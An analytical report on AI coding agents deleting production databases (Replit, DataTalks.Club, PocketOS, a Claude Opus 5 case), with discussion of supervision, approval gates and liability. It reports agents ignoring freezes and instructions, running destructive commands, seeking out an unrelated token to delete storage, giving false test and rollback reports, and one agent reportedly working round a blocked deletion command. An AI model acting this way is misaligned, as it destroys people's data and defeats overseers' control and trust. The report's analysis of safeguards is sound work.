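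SaaStr's objection still has merit. According to Replit's help page, *Plan Mode*, the user selects the mode in a menu beside the chat box, and Build mode is the default. When the user accepts a plan by clicking "Start building", the agent switches to Build mode and starts work. A user who forgets to switch back to Plan mode has ended the freeze, perhaps without noticing.

Plan mode also can't enforce a partial freeze. If Lemkin wanted the agent to redesign the home page but leave the database alone, he would have to use Build mode and type the restriction, and the agent could ignore it as before. Plan mode doesn't appear to lock a whole project either. By late 2026, Replit let the agent run several tasks in the background and let teammates start their own conversations about the same app. The user chooses Plan mode in the chat box, so an agent in another conversation could presumably keep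 building.

The autonomy settings that followed two weeks later address a different problem. In Replit's release notes, *September 19, 2025*, the company offered four levels:

| Level | What Replit's description promises |
|---|---|
| Low | The agent only carries out the task list |
| Medium | Adds a review of the code |
| High | Adds a review of the full app |
| Max | Completely autonomous planning |

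The agent carries out tasks even at the lowest level, so none of the settings is a freeze. They control how much the agent plans and checks its own work, and the description mentions no limit on the files or databases it may change. Choosing Low also removes the code review, which a cautious user might overlook in thinking it the safest setting. Replit's documentation from late 2026 lists agent modes called Free, Power and Max, which users choose according to the work and their budget. Plan and Build remain a separate choice.

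Separating the databases comes closer to an enforced freeze than either feature, at least for the live app. If the user does not publish, the agent's new code and schema changes stay in development, even if the agent misreads or ignores its instructions. This protection does not cover outside databases or other services the agent has credentials for. The agent can also still damage the project in the workspace whenever it is in Build mode, so Lemkin could still lose a day's work on an unpublished app.

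### Reports of data loss since the change

Customers have continued to report missing data on Replit's forum, but none of the reports establishes that an agent deleted rows from a separate production database. The reports are weak evidence either way, because most give few details and customers who recover their data quickly may never post.

The most informative case is *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, a thread last active in November 2025. The agent told a customer that documents, conversations and other records appeared to have been lost during a migration it had made for a new feature. It had also found the users table empty and added a default user. The customer asked whether Replit did not "now have safeguards in place", which suggests that the loss came after the July changes. It is unclear from the thread whether the data was in the development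 or the production database. The customer had copies elsewhere and could redo whatever was lost.

This case is also relevant to the documentation search. The agent was supposed to suggest a rollback when something went wrong, but in the message that the customer posted, it reported the loss without mentioning any way to restore the data. Another forum member explained that Replit kept backups. The agent may have mentioned them in a part of the conversation that the customer left out.

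In the 2026 thread *Development Database gone!*, a user asked how a development database could disappear. Someone replied by asking whether the data was gone or only the connection to it, and pointed out that Replit had recently changed how apps use the two databases. The cause remains unknown. An app that starts reading from a new, empty database looks much like one whose data an agent has deleted.

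Losing access to a database can be as damaging as losing its data. In *Replit-managed Neon DB locked out after agent ran ALTER ROLE*, contact1576 (2026) reported on 2 April that an app had been down for more than ten hours. ALTER ROLE is a command that can change a database login, including its password. contact1576 later deleted the post's text, so the claim that the agent was responsible now appears only in the title. In *Locked out of Replit-provisioned Neon database, production app down*, a user describes a very similar failure in a medical and legal app with more than 1,000 active cases, but writes "I accidentally changed the password". The two posts may concern the same event.

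If an agent did run that command, it had more power over a live app's database in April 2026 than Replit's current documentation allows, possibly because the app was an older one still running on a Neon development database, which the agent could change. The user who was locked out said the data was intact, but it is not clear that a rollback would have helped. Neon's support staff had told the user that only Replit could reset the password.

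## Whether the user could have supervised the agent

Replit promoted its tools to people "with 0 coding skills", and Lemkin was that kind of customer. Platformer described the product in 2026 as one where the user types a sentence and the agent designs, writes, tests, deploys and hosts the app. That leaves the user little to do except supervise.

To supervise an agent that runs commands, a user has to know what the agent can access, see an action before it takes effect, understand it, be able to stop it, and check the agent's report afterwards. Being unable to read code makes some of these requirements harder to meet, but on the night of the deletion Lemkin lacked several of them for other reasons.

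### Lemkin's position on the five requirements

Lemkin did not know what his agent could access. On 22 July, four days after he reported the deletion, he wrote that anyone using AI agents needs to "100% understand what data they can touch", according to SFist, and that this mattered more than he had understood a week earlier. Users don't need programming skills to understand this. Lemkin could have learned it from a label reading "live data" above the database, but in July 2025 Replit's customers mostly found out from other customers or after an accident.

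Lemkin had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", a directive that SFist also quotes and that the agent admitted disregarding. This was another typed instruction, and no published account mentions the agent pausing for his approval before the schema push. He saw only the result.

If the agent had shown the user "npm run db:push", he probably would not have recognised the danger and would have had to ask the agent what the command did. But a user does not need to read code to understand a message such as "This will delete 1,206 executives". Ordinary software can count the rows in a table before dropping it, so a platform could show that message without relying on the model's judgement.

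To stop the agent, Lemkin would have had to understand the command and react before it finished. A database can drop a small table in well under a second, so a user who starts reading when the command starts running is too late. Lemkin needed the agent to pause before running the command, or a way to withdraw its permission, and Replit offered him neither.

The user did best at checking the agent's report about the rollback, because he could try the rollback without technical knowledge. The false test results were harder to check because he saw them only through the agent.

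Lemkin's own advice after the incident was mostly about checking. TechTarget quotes one of his takeaways: "Accept your new role as QA (quality assurance) engineer," the person who tests software before customers use it. He added that this was the reality of software development rather than a limitation of vibe coding. Testing is good for finding broken pages, but it would not have saved the database, because a tester finds an empty table only after something has emptied it. Professional testers normally work in a separate environment, where emptying a table does no harm.

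### Should access depend on supervision?

Lemkin's position suggests that an agent should have no more access than its user can supervise. A user who can't recognise a destructive action can't be relied on to prevent it, so the remaining protection is to keep the agent away from any data the user can't risk losing. By this standard, Lemkin's agent should have had access to test records but not to live ones.

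Lemkin had come close to this view before the deletion. In his post of 12 July, he recommended vibe coding for prototypes, internal tools and learning, and said SaaStr would still buy software that had to work "at 3 AM when your biggest customer calls". But he was using the agent to build a product he hoped businesses would pay for.

Skilled users lose databases too, which weakens the argument. If someone who teaches infrastructure for a living can let an agent delete his own database, then expertise may not be what protects data, and a rule that gives experts more access could put more of their data at risk. Three incidents from 2026 provide a test of this.

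### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He managed its servers and database on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes infrastructure from written descriptions. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of the resources it manages. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on that list.

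On 26 February 2026, Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, recounts, he was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then took several steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found an empty list and began creating infrastructure that already existed.
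2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.
3. While Claude was doing this, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed Claude to it. Claude unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with the one describing the course platform.
4. Claude proposed "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this logical and let it run.

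The command deleted the platform's network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automated snapshots disappeared with the database.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop", but that mistake explains only the duplicates, not the deletion. With the nearly empty state file, "terraform destroy" would have removed only what Terraform had just created. The command became dangerous when the old state file replaced the nearly empty one, which Grigorev did not notice.

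He understood the command. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he teaches Terraform and, working by hand, would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run "destroy". He also says he had told Claude not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. Understanding an action also requires knowing what it will act on, and that changed when Claude unpacked the archive.

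### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane, describes a deletion on 24 April 2026. The company had given an agent in Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in its staging environment, a separate place for testing changes, which Lemkin had lacked.

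The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the production database, and apparently its backups, within nine seconds.

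The agent wrote in its confession that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the confession to Lemkin, this is weak evidence of why it acted. The rules it quoted prohibited guessing, and prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* also reports an instruction not to touch production, but Crane's post does not quote one.

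Crane initially restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars, but his customers had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping these customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who no longer had accounts at PocketOS.

Railway later recovered the database. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back. He also says the backups Crane believed were gone only looked unavailable after the deletion, and that Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disaster. Crane's mistake was reasonable, since Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted all its backups.

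### The Claude Opus 5 case, July 2026

The third case involves a newer model and a smaller loss. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and let it run commands and fix schema problems while it reworked some pages.

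The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", which compares database structures. Prisma can do this using a "shadow database", a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds from the project's migration files. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from outdated migration files, which left out two of the tables.

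A reviewer could easily have approved this command, because "diff" suggests a harmless comparison. The address after it made the command dangerous. The agent reported the damage within minutes and took the blame before being accused, which was better than what Lemkin's agent did. Its honest report helped the developer respond but could not restore the rows.

| | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Claude Opus 5 case |
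|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Move a second website to AWS | Routine work in staging | Rework a website's comparison pages |
| Access | The AWS account that held production, with permission prompts off | A token with rights over the whole Railway account | A direct connection to the live database |
| Missing check | Nobody checked which state file "destroy" would use | Railway's API asked for no confirmation and imposed no delay | Nobody had to approve a command that could reset the database |
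| Loss | Infrastructure and 2.5 years of course records | The production database; the backups seemed lost too | The contents of 22 tables, including users and reviews |
| Recovery | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours | A three-month-old backup, then full recovery by Railway | Partial, from backups and other sources |

### What expertise changed

These incidents show that expertise does not reliably prevent a deletion, but they cannot show how often it does, because newspapers rarely report cases in which a developer stops an agent in time. Grigorev's account includes one such success, although he missed a second mistake. According to Rootly, he expected about five or six new resources, so he knew something was wrong when Claude proposed a hundred. A beginner would not have known how many to expect.

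Expertise made a clearer difference to diagnosis. Grigorev worked out that the state file had changed, and he found an entry in AWS's event log proving that a backup had existed. Crane could publish the request that deleted the volume and explain which permission had allowed it. Lemkin had only the agent's account of the equivalent step in his case.

Lemkin, the non-coder, had the easiest recovery, needing only Replit's rollback and no specialist help. Grigorev had to buy a more expensive AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and then wait. Crane still had no answer from Railway 30 hours after the deletion. Their experiences differed because of what data each provider kept and how easily a customer could get at it. Grigorev had not known that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its automated backups, and he was lucky that AWS had retained a hidden copy.

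Skill mattered again after the emergency. Grigorev built a nightly routine that creates a new database from the latest backup, runs a query to check that it works, and keeps it ready as a replacement. He also stored copies outside Terraform's control and turned on deletion protection. Lemkin could not have built a comparable system without help, perhaps from the agent, and had to wait for Replit to separate his databases.

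The objection therefore weakens any rule that grants access based on people's qualifications more than one based on what they actually supervise. Grigorev was capable of checking the state file, but he let the command run without doing so.

### Approvals that developers switch off

Grigorev, like some other developers, found permission prompts a nuisance, and he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had disabled approval of individual commands because the interruptions slowed them down. Their development environments also contained credentials that gave access to production databases.

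During debugging, two of the agents issued commands to drop tables in production. The tables were temporary, and the developers had recently created them and meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost any data. A later review judged both actions authorised. But no check distinguished temporary tables from customer tables before the commands ran, so another task with the same settings could have deleted customer data.

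The story shows that people who could have read the commands arranged, for an ordinary reason, not to see them. Salomon and colleagues say it does not establish how common such set-ups are. They work for a security company, and the logs behind the story are confidential.

Leaving the prompts on does not guarantee that the user pays attention, either. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* cites an Anthropic analysis that found Claude Code's users approved a high proportion of requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. One reason may be that dangerous requests are rare among harmless ones. If an agent asks for approval 150 times a day and one request in 3,000 would destroy something valuable, the user sees a dangerous request about once every 20 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. If the agent asks only before changing or deleting live data,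 perhaps three times a day, the dangerous request is one in 60.

Salomon and colleagues recommend this kind of selectivity, with controls at the points where an action has serious consequences. They warn that badly placed approvals become "click-through theater". For the three developers, they suggest read-only access to production by default, temporary write access when a task requires it, and a separate authorisation before any change to the structure of a production database.

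An approval step also has to be able to stop the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, after which an agent can still carry out a rejected action, from a gate, which blocks the action. Lemkin's instruction that the agent show him all changes was advisory at best.

### Who should have prevented the loss

Masad accepted that Replit should have made the deletion impossible, and Crane asks the same of Railway and the makers of coding tools. Crane wants five changes: confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations and environments, backups stored away from the original data, published commitments on recovery times, and enforcement that does not depend on the model's instructions.

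Railway met some of the items on this list. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API, the interface that programs use, carried them out immediately. Abdelwahab says that the delay now applies to both and that Railway also waits before deleting backups. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS and Railway were working together on improvements.

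Crane writes that every Railway token effectively had unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens restricted to a single workspace or project, and that the customer had created one covering the whole account. He concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. A narrower token might not have protected PocketOS, because a token for managing the live product's domains would presumably have needed access to the production project. Abdelwahab does not say that a project token can be limited to domain changes.

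The case for holding platforms responsible is strongest when their customers cannot judge the risk. Abdelwahab acknowledges that many people now come to Railway through an agent, and that their experience varies more than the platform was designed for. One change to an API protects all of them, including those who never read the documentation. But a platform can't block every deletion, because customers sometimes want to delete things and automated systems depend on doing so without a person present. Delaying deletions so that customers can undo them deals with much of this conflict.

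Others hold the user more responsible. Grigorev writes, "This incident was my fault", and blames his reliance on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* agrees that he gave the agent broad permissions without restricting what it could do in production. Crane accepted less blame, and Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that he also drew criticism.

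Keeping an independent backup is good advice for anyone, because it also protects against mistakes by the platform and the user. Limiting access is harder. Grigorev did not know that AWS would delete his snapshots, and Crane did not know what his token could do. A platform that sells to people without coding skills can hardly expect them to find details that people who run software for a living miss.

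Grigorev has little faith in blocking particular commands. He told Rootly about a post in which an agent, prevented from using one deletion command, wrote a small program to do the same thing. The anecdote is secondhand, but it illustrates why he thinks an agent in development should have no way to reach production. But he still keeps everything in one AWS account, because separate accounts seem excessive for one person, and relies on his new backups.

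Analysts who commented on Lemkin's case mostly gave advice for organisations. Andrew Cornwall of Forrester Research told TechTarget that software development "should never rely on AI guardrails alone" and that firms should enforce the governance they already use for professional developers. That governance normally includes change control, in which someone other than the author reviews a change before it goes live. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, considered generative AI reliable only for short, well-defined tasks and thought every company's agents had the same problem. Torsten Volk of Enterprise Strategy Group warned against trading "understanding for speed". Matthew Flug of IDC called the incident a wake-up call but did not expect it to stop vibe coding.

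Change control works well when a second person understands the change. Lemkin was building alone, and the product's appeal was that he did not need an engineer. Grigorev, also working alone, told Rootly that approving his own requests in a formal pipeline would be overkill. For such users, either the platform has to do the second person's job or the agent has to stay away from live data.

Jarmak offers a useful principle for dividing the blame: "Assign responsibility only where control exists". Replit chose to put development and live data in one database, gave the agent access to it, and offered no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin could choose whether to keep a separate copy of his records and whether to continue using an agent that had already overwritten data and ignored instructions. On this principle, Replit bears most of the responsibility for the deletion. If Lemkin had kept no other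 copy and the data had been permanently lost, he would have shared responsibility for that loss.

#### How an insurer might see the case

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* approaches responsibility by examining whether a company could pass such a loss to an insurer. It scores three things from 0 to 3: whether an enforceable boundary limited the AI system, whether records could prove what happened, and whether insurance would cover the loss. It gives the Replit and PocketOS incidents identical scores.

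| Question | Score for both incidents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an enforceable boundary? | 0 | The agents could reach production despite their instructions |
| Could records prove what happened? | 2 | Public accounts suggest that the necessary records existed |
| Would insurance respond? | 1 | Existing policies might apply, depending on their wording |

The framework classifies a case as "unbounded" if it scores zero for the boundary, whatever its other scores. It gives no credit for a prohibition that exists only in a prompt, such as a freeze typed in capital letters. It treats human approval as only partial evidence of control, even if the user approves every command.

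The score of 2 for records looks generous in Lemkin's case. Replit presumably had logs, but a customer making a claim would need Replit to hand them over. The paper recommends settling access to logs in the contract with the supplier. An insurer that paid a claim might try to recover the money from the supplier, unless the contract capped the supplier's liability. No insurance claim over the Replit deletion has become public, and nobody has tested the framework against a large set of real claims.

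### What Lemkin did next

Lemkin stayed with Replit even though he wrote in his posts of 22 July, which SFist reproduces, that he was "not even a fan at this point at all". He said the app still had advantages, and the first he listed was that he knew it. He had tried a competing product the day before. Familiarity helps somewhat with supervision, because a user who has seen an agent fail in a particular way is more likely to recognise that failure the next time.

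Lemkin went on to build extensively with Replit. *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit* says he had seven apps in production within three months and more than 30,000 monthly users. SaaStr claimed in his workshop on building without a developer that five of its apps were collecting real data and bringing in revenue, but dismissed the idea that anyone could rebuild a major business product in 20 minutes. These figures come from Replit's marketing and Lemkin's own company, so they are better evidence that he kept using the product than of how well the apps worked.

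His advice to other non-coders also changed. After more than ten apps, SaaStr told founders that they would have to learn "some actual software development practices", though not coding itself. Users would therefore need to know more than Replit's promotion to people with no coding skills implied. SaaStr also described the agent as both an ally and a "pathological liar" that would make things up every day. The advice fits the five requirements fairly well, because a person can learn where data is stored, how to keep backups and how to test a restore without being able to program.

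By 2026, Lemkin was promoting Replit to people in the position he had been in. His conference in May offered more than ten classes taught with the company, which SaaStr advertised as "No coding experience required". In the same announcement, SaaStr added that "you have to actually know how" and presented the classes as the way to learn. According to SaaStr, Replit's chief executive attended the event, where Lemkin explained how he now ran his business with three people and more than 21 AI agents.
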